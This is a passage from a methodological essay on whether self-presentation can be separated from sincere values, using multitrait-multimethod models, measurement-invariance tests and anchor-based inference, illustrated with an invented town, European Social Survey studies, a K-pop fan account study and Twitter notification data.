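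The next criterion, which is harder to meet, is that a measure of tradition should also correlate more with other measures of tradition than with measures of other values in the same indicator. Tradition in messages passes, because its correlations with tradition elsewhere (0.35, 0.30 and 0.20) all exceed the 0.17 found within messages. Tradition in the questionnaire passes only against posts, since its other two correlations with tradition (0.30 and 0.24) are below the 0.36 found within the questionnaire. Tradition in behaviour fails every comparison, because church attendance correlates more with helping neighbours, which also takes free time, than with anything residents write about tradition.

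Finally, the values should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used to measure them. They do here, because tradition and benevolence always have the highest correlation, and tradition and stimulation always have the lowest.

The matrix also shows roughly how strong the method effects are. Tradition and benevolence correlate at 0.36 within the questionnaire but at 0.13 between posts and the questionnaire. Most of the difference comes from the questionnaire's method effect. A researcher who had measured only tradition could not have made this comparison.

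When Campbell and Fiske applied their criteria to published data, method effects were usually larger than trait differences. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12. The best data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46, higher than all but one of the 42 correlations with other traits. Because these traits are observable, measures of values are unlikely to agree more closely.

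### Value factors and method factors

Later researchers turned the design into a factor model. In the original version, each score depends on a value, a method and random error:

**xᵢₖ = λᵢₖ × Vᵢ + γᵢₖ × Mₖ + eᵢₖ**

Here i stands for the value and k for the indicator. Vᵢ is the value factor, Mₖ is the method factor, and λ and γ are the loadings on them. This version is called "correlated traits, correlated methods" because values may correlate with each other, and so may methods. Values must not correlate with methods, and the errors must not correlate with anything. The first condition would fail in the town if the residents who care least about tradition tried hardest to hide that.

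Twelve scores have 12 variances and 66 covariances, 78 numbers in all. If every factor has a variance of 1, the model has 12 value loadings, 12 method loadings, 12 error variances, 3 correlations between values and 6 between methods. That makes 45 parameters, so the 78 numbers seem more than enough to estimate them.

The estimation often fails to converge, or it produces impossible values, such as a negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that this happens even with simulated data constructed to fit the model. One reason is that a model can have fewer parameters than there are observed variances and covariances and still not be identified, meaning that more than one set of parameter values fits the data equally well. Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, cites earlier proofs that the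 model isn't identified if all the loadings on each factor are equal.

The algebra is short. Set all the loadings to 1 and let the factors have any variance. The covariance between value i in indicator k and value j in a different indicator l is then

**(covariance of values i and j) + (covariance of methods k and l)**

Suppose tradition and benevolence have a covariance of 0.3, and the method effects of posts and the questionnaire have a covariance of 0.1. The sum is 0.4, but it would be the same if the first were 0.4 and the second were zero. In general, a researcher can add a constant to every variance and covariance of the values and subtract it from every variance and covariance of the methods without changing the data. The constant can be any number that keeps all the variances possible.

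Real loadings are rarely exactly equal, but if they are close, these solutions fit the data almost equally well and sampling error can push the estimates far apart. Larger matrices and samples help, but the remaining ambiguity matters because the researcher wants to know whether something common to all 12 scores belongs to the values or to the methods.

### Correlated errors in place of method factors

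One way to stabilise the model is to drop the method factors and let the errors within each indicator correlate:

**xᵢₖ = λᵢₖ × Vᵢ + eᵢₖ**

Statisticians call this version correlated uniquenesses. A uniqueness is the part of a score that the value doesn't explain. The model has 39 parameters: 12 loadings, 12 error variances, 12 error covariances (three for each indicator) and 3 correlations between values. Eid reports that it gave proper solutions in most applications.

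This model is stable, but it can't separate method effects from random error, so it underestimates reliability. In the invented town, it would estimate the questionnaire's reliability at 0.36, the share of variance due to the value, although 0.61 of the variance is consistent.

The model also requires method effects in different indicators to be unrelated. If an agreeable self-image affects both the posts and the questionnaire, the model has no error covariance to account for it, so it attributes the resulting agreement to the values.

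### One method as the reference

Eid takes a different approach. The researcher chooses one indicator as the reference and defines everything else in relation to it. Let Tᵢ be a resident's score on value i in the reference indicator, free of random error. Every other indicator l then follows

**xᵢₗ = μᵢₗ + λᵢₗ × Tᵢ + γᵢₗ × Mₗ + eᵢₗ**

where μ is an intercept and Mₗ is a method factor for indicator l. The method factor contains the part of the error-free score that the reference can't predict, so it is by definition unrelated to Tᵢ for the same value. There is no method factor for the reference itself. With four indicators, this leaves 9 method loadings and 3 correlations between methods, and the total falls to 39 parameters. Eid shows that the model is identified even in some cases where the original version is not.

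The model requires that the error-free scores be linearly related to the reference scores, that the errors be uncorrelated, and that one method factor account for an indicator's departures from the reference on every value. The last assumption is hard to meet for values, because residents who overstate tradition in posts, compared with their messages, would also have to overstate benevolence in a fixed proportion. But Anna's customers may reward her for praising the procession without caring what she posts about helping people.

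The more basic difficulty is that the meaning of the value factor depends on which measure is the reference. If messages are the reference, Anna's tradition value is defined by what she consistently tells her sister, including what she says to please her sister. The model then treats her higher score in posts as a method effect. If posts are the reference, it treats the same gap as a method effect in her messages. Either way, the model measures departures from one indicator, and none of the four indicators measures her sincere values without bias.

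Eid's measure of convergent validity, the share of an indicator's error-free variance that the reference explains, can't show which reference is better. It is a squared correlation, so it stays the same when the indicator and the reference are swapped. In the invented town, messages explain 55 percent of the error-free variance in posts, and posts explain 55 percent of the error-free variance in messages.

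Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model's results biased. Castro-Schilo, Widaman and Grimm generated data from the original model, fitted other versions to them, and found that correlated uniquenesses and Eid's model gave partly biased estimates of how the traits relate to outside variables. Geiser, Koch and Eid (2014) responded to that comparison in *Data-Generating Mechanisms Versus Constructively-Defined Latent Variables in Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis*. The main issue, as their title suggests, is how the latent variable is defined. If a researcher defines tradition as what people say in messages, its estimated correlation with voting may be correct for that quantity but wrong for how much people sincerely value tradition.

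### The true score model

Survey researchers often use a version by Willem Saris and Frank Andrews, which separates random error from method effects in two steps. Oberski, in *A tutorial on estimating ‘true-score’ multitrait-multimethod models with lavaan in R*, explains that a true score here is only the average answer a person would give if someone could repeat the question and wipe the person's memory in between. It can be biased. With all variables scaled to a variance of 1, the equations are

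**x = r × T + e**

**T = v × V + m × M**

The first equation links the answer x to the true score T through a reliability coefficient r. The second splits the true score into the value V and the method M, with a validity coefficient v and a method coefficient m. Nothing else enters the true score, so v² + m² = 1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a value loading λ of r × v and a method loading γ of r × m, so the model is the ordinary one written differently. Oberski's version also assumes that the methods are uncorrelated and that each method affects all the traits equally on the original scale. For the town, that reduces the 12 method loadings to 4 method variances and the total to 31 parameters.

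Oberski fitted the model to answers from 1,771 Dutch participants in the European Social Survey, using three questions about enjoying life, each asked in three versions. For the first version of the question on learning new things, r was 0.77, v was 0.96 and m was 0.28. The trait therefore accounted for 55 percent of the variance (r²v²), the method for 4 percent (r²m²) and random error for 41 percent (1 − r²). The validity coefficient v was lower for the third version, at 0.89.

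A validity of 0.96 doesn't rule out exaggeration, because it compares only different ways of asking people about themselves. Someone who likes to seem curious can exaggerate on all three versions, and the exaggeration then counts as part of the trait. Oberski calls the term "validity" "super-confusing". He also left out the second version's method factor because its estimated variance was close to zero, which sets that version's validity to exactly 1 by definition.

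| Version | What absorbs method effects | Assumption about methods | Parameters for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, correlated methods | A factor for each indicator | Unrelated to the values | 45 |
| Correlated uniquenesses | Correlated errors within each indicator | Unrelated to each other | 39 |
| One method fewer | A factor for each indicator except the reference | Departures from the reference | 39 |
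| True score | One variance for each indicator | Unrelated to each other, equal effect on all values | 31 |

### Back to the matrix

Marsh and colleagues argue that these difficulties leave researchers without a good option. The original version is closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea but often fails, the stable versions restrict method effects, and experts disagree on which to use. Campbell and Fiske's original criteria are easy to apply, but they rely on correlations weakened by random error and have no formal tests.

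Marsh and colleagues therefore keep the criteria and improve the matrix. They estimate a latent variable for each combination of trait and method, from several questions where possible, which removes random error from the correlations. In the town, this would raise the agreement between posts and the questionnaire from 0.42 to 0.67. They then calculate a standard error for each comparison to test whether one set of correlations really exceeds another. They also treat traits and methods as equally meaningful, because what one researcher calls a method effect may interest another.

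The demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States who took part in a 2007 international study of mathematics and science. The traits are self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspiration. Five school subjects take the place of methods, namely mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology. Each trait paired with each subject is a latent variable, which gives 25 latent variables and 300 correlations between them.

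The same trait correlated at 0.43 on average across school subjects. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. For mathematics, the same-subject difference was zero. The students' motivation therefore depended almost as much on the subject as on the kind of motivation.

In one example, self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 supports self-concept as a distinct trait but counts equally against mathematics as a distinct domain, because in this comparison evidence for one is necessarily evidence against the other.

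Marsh and colleagues also find that traits and subjects interact, so the effect of a subject differs from trait to trait. The factor models above add the two effects, so they can't detect this interaction. Values probably interact with methods too, since an audience that rewards tradition may not care about stimulation.

The demonstration is convincing as a statistical procedure, and its simple model should rarely fail to converge. Removing random error requires several separate scores for each value in each indicator, ideally three or more, but achievement and aspiration had only one each in every subject. The demonstration also doesn't test whether people describe themselves sincerely, because subjects aren't different sources of evidence and every trait except achievement is self-reported.

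### A good impression in every method

Suppose some residents want to seem respectable, to themselves as well as to others. They overstate tradition and benevolence and play down stimulation in everything they write, answer or do. This bias affects several values and all the indicators, so it does not behave like a method effect. The models with unrelated methods can attribute it only to the values. In Eid's model, it counts as part of the values by definition because it is part of the reference scores. In the original version, correlated method factors could capture it, but only if it affected the three values in the same proportions as each method effect does. Even then, the data might not show whether it belonged in those factors.

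In the invented matrix, the value factors correlate at 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. Suppose that the three sincere values are unrelated and that respectability produces all of these correlations. By the formula for three indicators, respectability would then have to account for 60 percent of the tradition factor (0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2), 15 percent of the benevolence factor and 27 percent of the stimulation factor. All 66 correlations would stay the same, so every criterion would give the same result and every model would fit as well as before.

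Campbell and Fiske saw the problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61 percent of the systematic variation came from a general factor, which affected both subjects and both kinds of question. This factor might have been general competence, perhaps from working in industry, or familiarity with tests, or an effect of the multiple-choice format that all the questions shared. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it "remains uninterpretable" without more varied traits and methods. They claimed only relative validity for their design, meaning variation specific to a trait beyond what the methods share. In the town, more varied methods would help only if at least one of them was unaffected by respectability, and even a diary may be affected.

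The student data contain a smaller component of this kind. Marsh and colleagues attribute 15 percent of the variation to differences between students that hold across all traits and subjects. Some students may be keener and more able overall, or some may describe themselves more favourably in most of their answers.

### Do opposed values help?

According to Schwartz's circle, people who value tradition highly should tend to value stimulation less, which might provide the missing check. If some residents rate everything as important in every indicator, their scores for both values rise together, which weakens the expected opposition. A researcher who found that tradition and stimulation rose together across indicators would therefore have good reason to suspect a general bias.

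The check is weak, however, because the theory predicts the order of the correlations better than their size. Suppose the sincere correlation between tradition and stimulation is −0.4, and a uniform tendency adds 0.2 to every covariance. Every measured correlation is then wrong, but tradition and stimulation still correlate negatively, and tradition still correlates more with benevolence than with stimulation, as the theory predicts.

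A wish to look respectable is harder to detect, because it affects opposed values in opposite directions. The four values that Schwartz and colleagues linked to socially desirable answers, including tradition and benevolence, form one side of the circle. If people overstate them together, the bias follows the pattern the theory predicts and makes the data fit the circle better. Comparing opposed values would reveal a bias that raises both, such as a wish to seem both devout and adventurous.

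### What centring removes and what it costs

Schwartz's correction for the portrait questionnaire, called centring, subtracts a person's average score from each of that person's scores. A researcher could apply it to the values within each of the four indicators. In the invented town, this would remove all four method effects, because each effect raises the three values equally.

Centring doesn't cancel a bias in only one value. Suppose Anna overstates tradition by 1.5 points in her posts but reports benevolence and stimulation accurately. Her average rises by 0.5, so after centring, tradition is still 1 point too high and the other two are each 0.5 too low. With ten values, the others would each be only 0.15 too low, but tradition would still be 1.35 too high.

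Centring also discards real differences in how much people care overall. A resident who cares deeply about everything and one who cares about very little can end up with identical scores. This loss may be acceptable if importance is relative, as Schwartz holds. But centred scores can't show whether a town's residents value tradition more than they did ten years ago, only whether tradition has become more important to them relative to other values.

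Centring itself creates negative correlations between values, because each person's centred scores must add up to zero. Three unrelated values with equal variances correlate at −0.5 after centring, and ten correlate at −0.11. A researcher who treated these correlations as evidence for the circle would partly be mistaking an effect of centring for a relationship between the values.

Centring also leaves the models less information. With three values, any two centred scores in an indicator determine the third, so the town's data contain only eight independent scores. These give 36 variances and covariances, fewer than the 45 parameters of the original model or the 39 of the next two versions. Using all ten values reduces the loss, but the researcher must then find behaviour, posts and messages that bear on each one.

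Respectability survives all this. Return to the case where it produces every correlation between the value factors, and compare its share of each factor before and after centring:

| Value | Share before centring | Share after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 60 percent | 47 percent |
| Benevolence | 15 percent | 6 percent |
| Stimulation | 27 percent | 54 percent |

Centring makes tradition and benevolence somewhat better measures of the sincere values, but it doubles the distortion in stimulation. The researcher would see neither change, because completely sincere residents could have produced the same correlations.

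## When can measures from different audiences be put on one scale?

The town's researcher may also want to compare what residents write for different audiences, or this year's public posts with private messages from ten years ago. For either comparison, a score of 4 must mean the same thing in both sets of writing. Statisticians call this measurement invariance, meaning that an indicator relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group or context.

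Suppose the researcher scores four themes in posts and in messages, each from 1 to 6. The themes are feast days, church, grandparents and old recipes. For theme k and audience a, the measurement equation becomes

**xₖₐ = νₖₐ + λₖₐ × V + eₖₐ**

Here ν is the intercept, λ is the loading, V is the sincere value and e is everything else. The scores keep their original scale, because rescaling each audience's scores to an average of zero would erase the differences between audiences.

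### Four levels of invariance

| Level | Equation | What must be equal | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | xₖₐ = νₖₐ + λₖₐ × V + eₖₐ | Which themes reflect the value | Structure |
| Metric | xₖₐ = νₖₐ + λₖ × V + eₖₐ | Loadings as well | Relations between the value and other things |
| Scalar | xₖₐ = νₖ + λₖ × V + eₖₐ | Intercepts as well | Averages of the value |
| Strict | Scalar, with error variance θₖ for every audience | Error variances as well | Spread and reliability of the raw scores |

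*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives the equations for the first three levels. Each level drops one more audience subscript.

Configural invariance fails if a theme reflects the value in only one setting. For example, residents might write about their grandparents in letters to their families because they are attached to old customs, but write about them in public only to support a campaign for higher pensions.

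Equal loadings mean that a one-point difference in sincere value goes with the same difference in a theme's score in both settings. Suppose residents who differ by one point in sincere value differ by 0.5 points on the church theme in their messages but by only 0.2 in their posts, because nearly everyone praises the church in public. The church score from posts would then predict votes less well than the score from messages, even though the sincere value is equally related to voting in both cases.

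Equal intercepts mean that the audience adds no constant shift. If the loadings are equal, and residents with a sincere value of 3 on church average 3.0 in messages and 3.5 in posts, the intercepts differ by half a point.

Scalar (or "strong") invariance requires people with the same latent value to have the same expected score across groups, while strict invariance also requires their scores to vary by the same amount (*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, 2025). Short posts would probably violate strict invariance, since a few words are a noisier sample than a long message. For values that people either hold or don't, the nearest equivalent to strict invariance is Hui and Walter's assumption that two populations have equal error rates.

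### What the tests compare

The four models are nested, so each one adds equalities to the one before. A researcher fits them in order and checks whether the fit gets much worse. The traditional check is a chi-square test of the difference in fit, but in large samples it rejects models over trivial differences. Many researchers therefore use cut-offs that Chen derived from simulations. One is for the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit. Zercher and colleagues report that, for samples above 300, a level fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and one of two other fit measures also worsens beyond its own limit.

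With four themes and two groups of writers, the scalar model requires four pairs of intercepts to be equal, but it also adds one unknown, the difference between the groups' average values. That leaves three conditions that the data can violate. The scalar test therefore checks whether a single difference in the value can account for the gaps in all four themes. It can't show whether that difference is real, because the model treats any shift that the themes share as a difference in the value.

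The metric test has the same limitation. If a public audience shrinks every loading by a third, a model with equal loadings can still fit, but it will underestimate how much the writers of the posts differ in their values.

### Half a point higher in public

Suppose the researcher has messages from ten years ago and posts from this year. Every theme has a loading of 0.5 in both, and every theme averages 3.0 in the messages and 3.5 in the posts. For each theme,

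**gap = change in intercept + loading × change in value**

There is again one more unknown than there are equations, so all of these accounts fit perfectly:

| Account | Change in value | Change in each intercept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town came to value tradition more | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the audience matters | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Some of each | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The town values tradition less and hides it | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

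If the researcher assumes that recipes have the same intercept in both settings, only the first account remains, and the value has risen by a full point. Assuming that a second theme is also invariant adds a check, because both themes must then imply the same rise. They do here, but they would also agree if the audience had inflated both.

Some audience effects can be detected when the loadings are unequal. If feast days had a loading of 0.8 and recipes one of 0.2, a half-point gap in each would imply a rise in the value of about 0.6 points based on feast days and 2.5 based on recipes, so the scalar model would fit badly. But an audience that rewards tradition probably inflates the clearest signs of it most, and the test would miss a shift in proportion to the loadings.

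If the same residents write both the posts and the messages in the same week, and the loadings are equal, the whole half-point difference must be distortion, because sincere values by definition don't depend on the audience. The researcher still can't tell whether the posts are half a point too high, the messages are half a point too low, or both are wrong.

*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) draws a similar distinction for surveys. Most of its countries appear in more than one survey programme, so researchers can see that the programmes disagree about the same country, but they can't so easily see whether one programme works differently in two countries.

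### When most themes shift together

Researchers seldom find that all the intercepts are equal, so they have developed methods for comparing averages when some differ. Each method relies on an assumption about how the biases are distributed.

Partial invariance requires at least two indicators of a value to have equal loadings and intercepts in every group, and lets the others differ. When researchers don't know which indicators are invariant, they usually free the intercept that would most improve the model's fit if allowed to differ between groups.

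Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov's alignment method starts from the configural model and doesn't require any parameter to be exactly equal across groups. It chooses the group averages and variances that minimize the total penalty for differences between groups in loadings and intercepts. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium ones. The method therefore tends to select solutions in which a few indicators are badly biased and most are almost unbiased.

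Approximate Bayesian invariance gives each difference between groups a prior, a distribution describing how large the researcher expects the difference to be before seeing the data. The prior has a mean of zero and a small variance, such as 0.01 or 0.05. This method is suitable when every indicator is slightly biased and the biases roughly cancel out. After fitting the model, researchers free any parameter that falls outside the permitted range and fit the model again.

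Return to the posts and the older messages, and suppose that the town's sincere value hasn't changed. The public audience has raised feast days, church and grandparents by half a point each and left recipes alone. The true change in the value is zero, but the methods give these estimates:

| Method | Assumption about the biases | Estimated rise in the value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | At least two themes have none | 1 |
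| Alignment | Most themes have almost none | 1 |
| Approximate Bayesian invariance | All are small and average zero | 0.75, then 1 after freeing recipes |

With partial invariance, freeing the intercept for recipes produces a perfect fit, because the other three themes agree. Alignment favors a one-point rise in the value because it gives a smaller total penalty. If the value hasn't changed, three intercepts differ by 0.5, and the penalty is 3 × √0.5 = 2.12. If the value has risen by a point, only the recipes intercept differs, and the penalty is √0.5 = 0.71. The Bayesian model attributes the average gap of 0.375 to the value, which at a loading of 0.5 implies a rise of 0.75 points. Recipes then differ most from the other themes, so the researcher frees their intercept, and the estimate rises to 1 point.

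All three methods identify the only unbiased theme as the biased one. They work well when a few indicators are biased for unrelated reasons, such as a bad translation or a local meaning of one word. But an audience pushes most themes in the direction it rewards, and adding more themes doesn't help if the audience inflates most of those too. If it raises all four themes by half a point, even the full scalar model fits perfectly and no method detects a problem.

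The choice of method can also affect published results. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) used alignment to reanalyse a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions. A partial-invariance model failed to converge, and some rankings depended on how the researchers computed the scores. The paper also notes that experts still debate whether meaningful comparison requires invariance.

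### Schwartz's questionnaires across countries

The largest tests of invariance for values compare countries. In *Bringing values back in*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed how 39,596 people in 20 countries responded to the 21 portraits in the first round of the European Social Survey. They could separate only seven values, because three pairs of neighbouring values, including tradition and conformity, correlated too highly. The seven-value model had a CFI of 0.91, which stayed at 0.91 when they required equal loadings across countries. It fell to 0.82 when they also required equal intercepts, so they accepted metric invariance but rejected scalar invariance.

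Some pairs of countries could still be compared. For Denmark and Spain, the model fitted acceptably once five of the 21 intercepts were allowed to differ between the two countries, including the one for the portrait of a humble and modest person. Spaniards then scored 0.10 points higher on the combined value of tradition and conformity and 0.91 points higher on security. This comparison depends on the other 16 portraits being unbiased. If Spaniards overstate security on both of its portraits, the estimated difference in security will include that overstatement.

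The audience also varied by country. Davidov and colleagues report that 86 percent of respondents answered the portraits with the interviewer present, while 12 percent returned them by post. Almost all respondents in Finland and Sweden, and half of those in Norway, replied by post. A difference between Spain and Finland could therefore partly reflect whether people answered in front of a stranger or alone.

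Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, extended the tests to the second round. Zercher and colleagues summarise the work on the first three rounds as establishing only metric invariance across most countries, but scalar invariance over time within countries. Tracking one population's values over time is therefore better supported than ranking several populations. However, a gradual change in self-image could be mistaken for a change in values.

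Zercher and colleagues studied universalism, which covers tolerance, equality and care for nature and is the only value with three portraits. They treated each of 15 countries in each of six rounds as a separate group, which gave 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. The exact test, with one intercept freed, allowed them to compare averages across only 37 of the groups, while the approximate Bayesian test allowed it across 73.

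The method affected the conclusions about change. In Poland, the raw scores rose considerably between 2002 and 2012, but the approximate model showed no difference. In Ireland, the raw scores stayed level, but the model showed a slight increase. Zercher and colleagues conclude that the raw scores are biased, because only the approximate model fitted acceptably. That seems too confident. Their measure of Bayesian fit should be around 0.50 for a good model, but it reached only 0.052. Also, under their prior variance of 0.05, differences between intercepts of up to about 0.44 points are unremarkable, and a difference that large on a six-point scale could hide or create a trend.

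Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues, in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied the approximate method to the whole questionnaire, using 274,447 respondents from 15 countries over six rounds. It succeeded in almost all rounds for openness to change (which includes stimulation) and self-enhancement (which includes power), but in only some of the countries for conservation (which includes tradition) and self-transcendence (which includes benevolence). The values that Schwartz and colleagues linked to socially desirable answers belong to these last two groups. Local differences in what counts as respectable would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how people understand religion and custom.

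A longer questionnaire didn't remove the problem. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a version with 57 portraits measuring 19 narrower values on 53,472 people. Metric invariance held for three of the four broad groups of values and nearly held for self-enhancement. Scalar invariance failed for all four. For conservation, the CFI fell from 0.940 to 0.933 when loadings were held equal, and to 0.865 when intercepts were held equal too. Schwartz and Cieciuch expected scalar invariance to fail across so many cultural groups, and they warn against comparing the groups' averages.

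*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* extends the European data to 2024, with 374,565 respondents in 261 samples, and finds that Schwartz's model of values fits the data overall. This supports the structure of the theory, but ranking countries would also require equal intercepts.

These results favour studying how values relate to votes or religious practice over asking which country values tradition most. Even where invariance holds, it doesn't show that the answers are sincere, because the loadings and intercepts would still be equal if people in all 49 groups exaggerated in the same way.

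### The same writers on two accounts

The obvious test for writing is to collect public and private texts by the same people. Researchers can seldom do this because they need each writer's permission to read the private texts. Hogan (2025), in *K-Pop Fans’ Main and Priv Accounts*, got permission from nine fans of Korean pop music who each had two Twitter (now X) accounts, a main one that anyone could read and search and a private one that only approved followers could read. Hogan collected 44,097 posts (605,066 words) and used the program LIWC to count the words in several emotional categories.

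| Share of words | Main account | Private account |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 3.06 percent | 3.02 percent |
| Negative emotion | 1.43 percent | 2.63 percent |
| Anger | 0.50 percent | 1.00 percent |
| Anxiety | 0.18 percent | 0.31 percent |
| Sadness | 0.36 percent | 0.52 percent |

The share of negative words differed significantly between the accounts, but the share of positive words did not. Hogan infers that the fans suppress negativity in public but don't add cheerfulness. Ten of the eleven fans she interviewed said they used the private account to express themselves more freely, for example by complaining about work or criticising a band.

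If positive and negative words were two indicators of contentment, these figures would suggest that the audience shifts the intercept of one indicator but not the other. A researcher who relied on negative words would find the same people less content on one account than on the other. This is evidence that audience effects can be uneven, and that the choice of which words to count can determine the result.

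But the study can't establish that the intercepts differ, because people's feelings may also differ between accounts. One fan said that when her mood is very low she stops considering her audience and posts freely. Others choose the private account when they want to complain. More angry words may therefore reflect more anger at the time of writing, or more posts about annoying subjects. An experiment that assigned the audience would remove this choice. This is less of a problem for sincere values, which shouldn't change between posts, but writers could still choose different topics for different accounts.

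The study also cannot test whether the loadings are equal, meaning that differences between people in the underlying feeling show up equally strongly in both accounts. Nine people are far too few for a factor model, however much each one writes. Hogan recruited them through her own network, so they may also share habits that other writers don't. The significance test treats the two accounts as if they belonged to different people, so it doesn't use the main advantage of the design, which is that each person has both. LIWC counted emotional words, while a study of values would need to score themes such as custom or independence, ideally with several themes for each value and hundreds of writers.

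Even that larger study would have no neutral setting to compare with the public one. The private accounts had about 53 followers on average and the main accounts 189, and nine of the eleven fans said most or all of their private account's followers also followed their main account. Hogan regards the private account as a backstage where people can relax, but she cites research on Instagram suggesting that a second account is another stage with its own expectations. If friends follow a private account to read complaints, its owner may exaggerate the complaints.

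## Can one trusted signal anchor the rest?

Because no setting is known to be neutral, the researcher has to assume something about at least one indicator. The strongest assumption is that one indicator, the anchor, relates to the sincere value in an exactly known way. Weaker assumptions are easier to believe but give less precise answers.

### "See less often"

Websites that recommend content have a problem similar to that of the town's researcher, because people click on things they don't value, perhaps out of anger, temptation or curiosity. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) tries to infer which notifications Twitter users valued from how they responded to them. It treats value as a yes-or-no latent variable and clicks, replies and other actions as its indicators.

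One study used the "See less often" button on notifications as its anchor, assuming that a user who presses it never values the notification. It then interpreted the other actions by how often they occurred together with the anchor.

The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the user did. Among notifications with the same pattern of other actions, users must press the button at different rates for valued and unvalued ones.
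- It doesn't influence any other action. This is reasonable for a button that people usually press last.
- Once a user has pressed it, the actions that made pressing more likely carry no further information about value. A press after a click is as damning as a press without one.

Take all notifications with one pattern of actions, such as a click and no reply. Let s₁ be the rate at which users press the button when they value such a notification and s₀ the rate when they don't. Then

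**P(pattern, press) = s₁ × P(pattern, valued) + s₀ × P(pattern, not valued)**

**P(pattern, no press) = (1 − s₁) × P(pattern, valued) + (1 − s₀) × P(pattern, not valued)**

The left-hand sides come from the data. If s₁ and s₀ are known, two unknowns remain, and inverting the two-by-two matrix of rates gives both. The inversion works only if s₁ and s₀ differ, which the first assumption guarantees. Dividing P(pattern, valued) by the total probability of the pattern gives the probability that a user values a notification, given what the user did with it.

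Since no one presses the button on a valued notification, s₁ is zero, and the solution becomes

**probability of value = 1 − (rate of presses for this pattern) / s₀**

An action is therefore evidence of value if people who take it seldom press the button.

### What the researchers set by hand

The data don't supply s₀, so Milli and colleagues obtained it by fixing several other quantities. They assumed that users value half of all notifications and never value one after pressing the button on it. They also needed to know how often users click on or open notifications they value, because both actions affect who presses the button.

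To estimate how value affects behaviour, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that value affects behaviour in the same way in both sets. Suppose users open 10 percent of the random notifications and 25 percent of the chosen ones. Then they open 10 percent of the notifications they don't value and 40 percent of those they do, since the average of 10 and 40 is 25. If users had valued 20 percent of the random notifications, the same data would give rates of 0 percent for unvalued notifications and 50 percent for valued ones. Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may raise clicking without raising value.

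They argue that the overall share of valued notifications matters little, because they only want to rank notifications and changing the share just rescales the results. The share matters a great deal for the town, because the researcher wants to find out what share of residents value tradition, and this method requires that number as an input.

### How the estimates moved

Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of the model to three days of notifications sent to millions of users. The first assumes that all actions are independent once value is fixed. The second adds technical prerequisites, such as having to open a notification before replying. The third also lets clicking and opening affect whether users select "See less often".

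| Action | Probability of value: full independence | With prerequisites | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |

The zeros in the first column were originally negative estimates, which Milli and colleagues raised to zero for eight of the 13 actions. With half of all notifications valued, s₀ is twice the overall rate of presses, so any action with a press rate above s₀ gets a negative probability. The raw estimate for clicks was −1.19, which implies that users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often after a click as they did overall, probably because they had to read a notification before they could decide against it.

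In the second version, most actions counted as evidence against value. Milli and colleagues investigated, noticed the link between reading and pressing, and added it. The estimates then looked sensible, with a retweet counting for more than a watched video.

They also judged validity by checking whether the estimates matched their expectations, after those same expectations had led them to revise the model. They didn't use engagement figures because doing so would assume the point in question. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers about which content people value, but the paper reports no such comparison. It shows that a plausible model exists, but a wrong model could have looked plausible too. The changes across the table show how much the estimates depend on assumed links between actions.

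### An anchor for the town

The equivalent for tradition would be an action that nobody who values tradition would take. Suppose residents can sign a petition to abolish the procession, and only people who don't value tradition sign. Half the town, 150 people, values tradition. Of the other 150, 30 sign, so s₀ is 0.2.

Suppose also that 160 residents praise tradition in their posts, and that 100 of them mean it. If the 60 insincere ones are as likely to sign as anyone else who doesn't value tradition, 12 of them sign. The formula correctly gives 1 − (12/160)/0.2, or 62.5 percent. But people who praise customs they don't care about are probably reluctant to sign a public petition against them. If only 6 of them sign and 24 others do, the estimate rises to 81 percent. Everyone who signs is still indifferent to tradition, but the estimate is too high because people's concern for their image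 affects both what they post and whether they sign.

Milli and colleagues could add a link from clicking to the anchor because they had two sets of notifications and assumed what share of each set was valuable. To do the same, the town's researcher would need two groups of residents with known shares of people who value tradition, and so would need to know the answer in advance.

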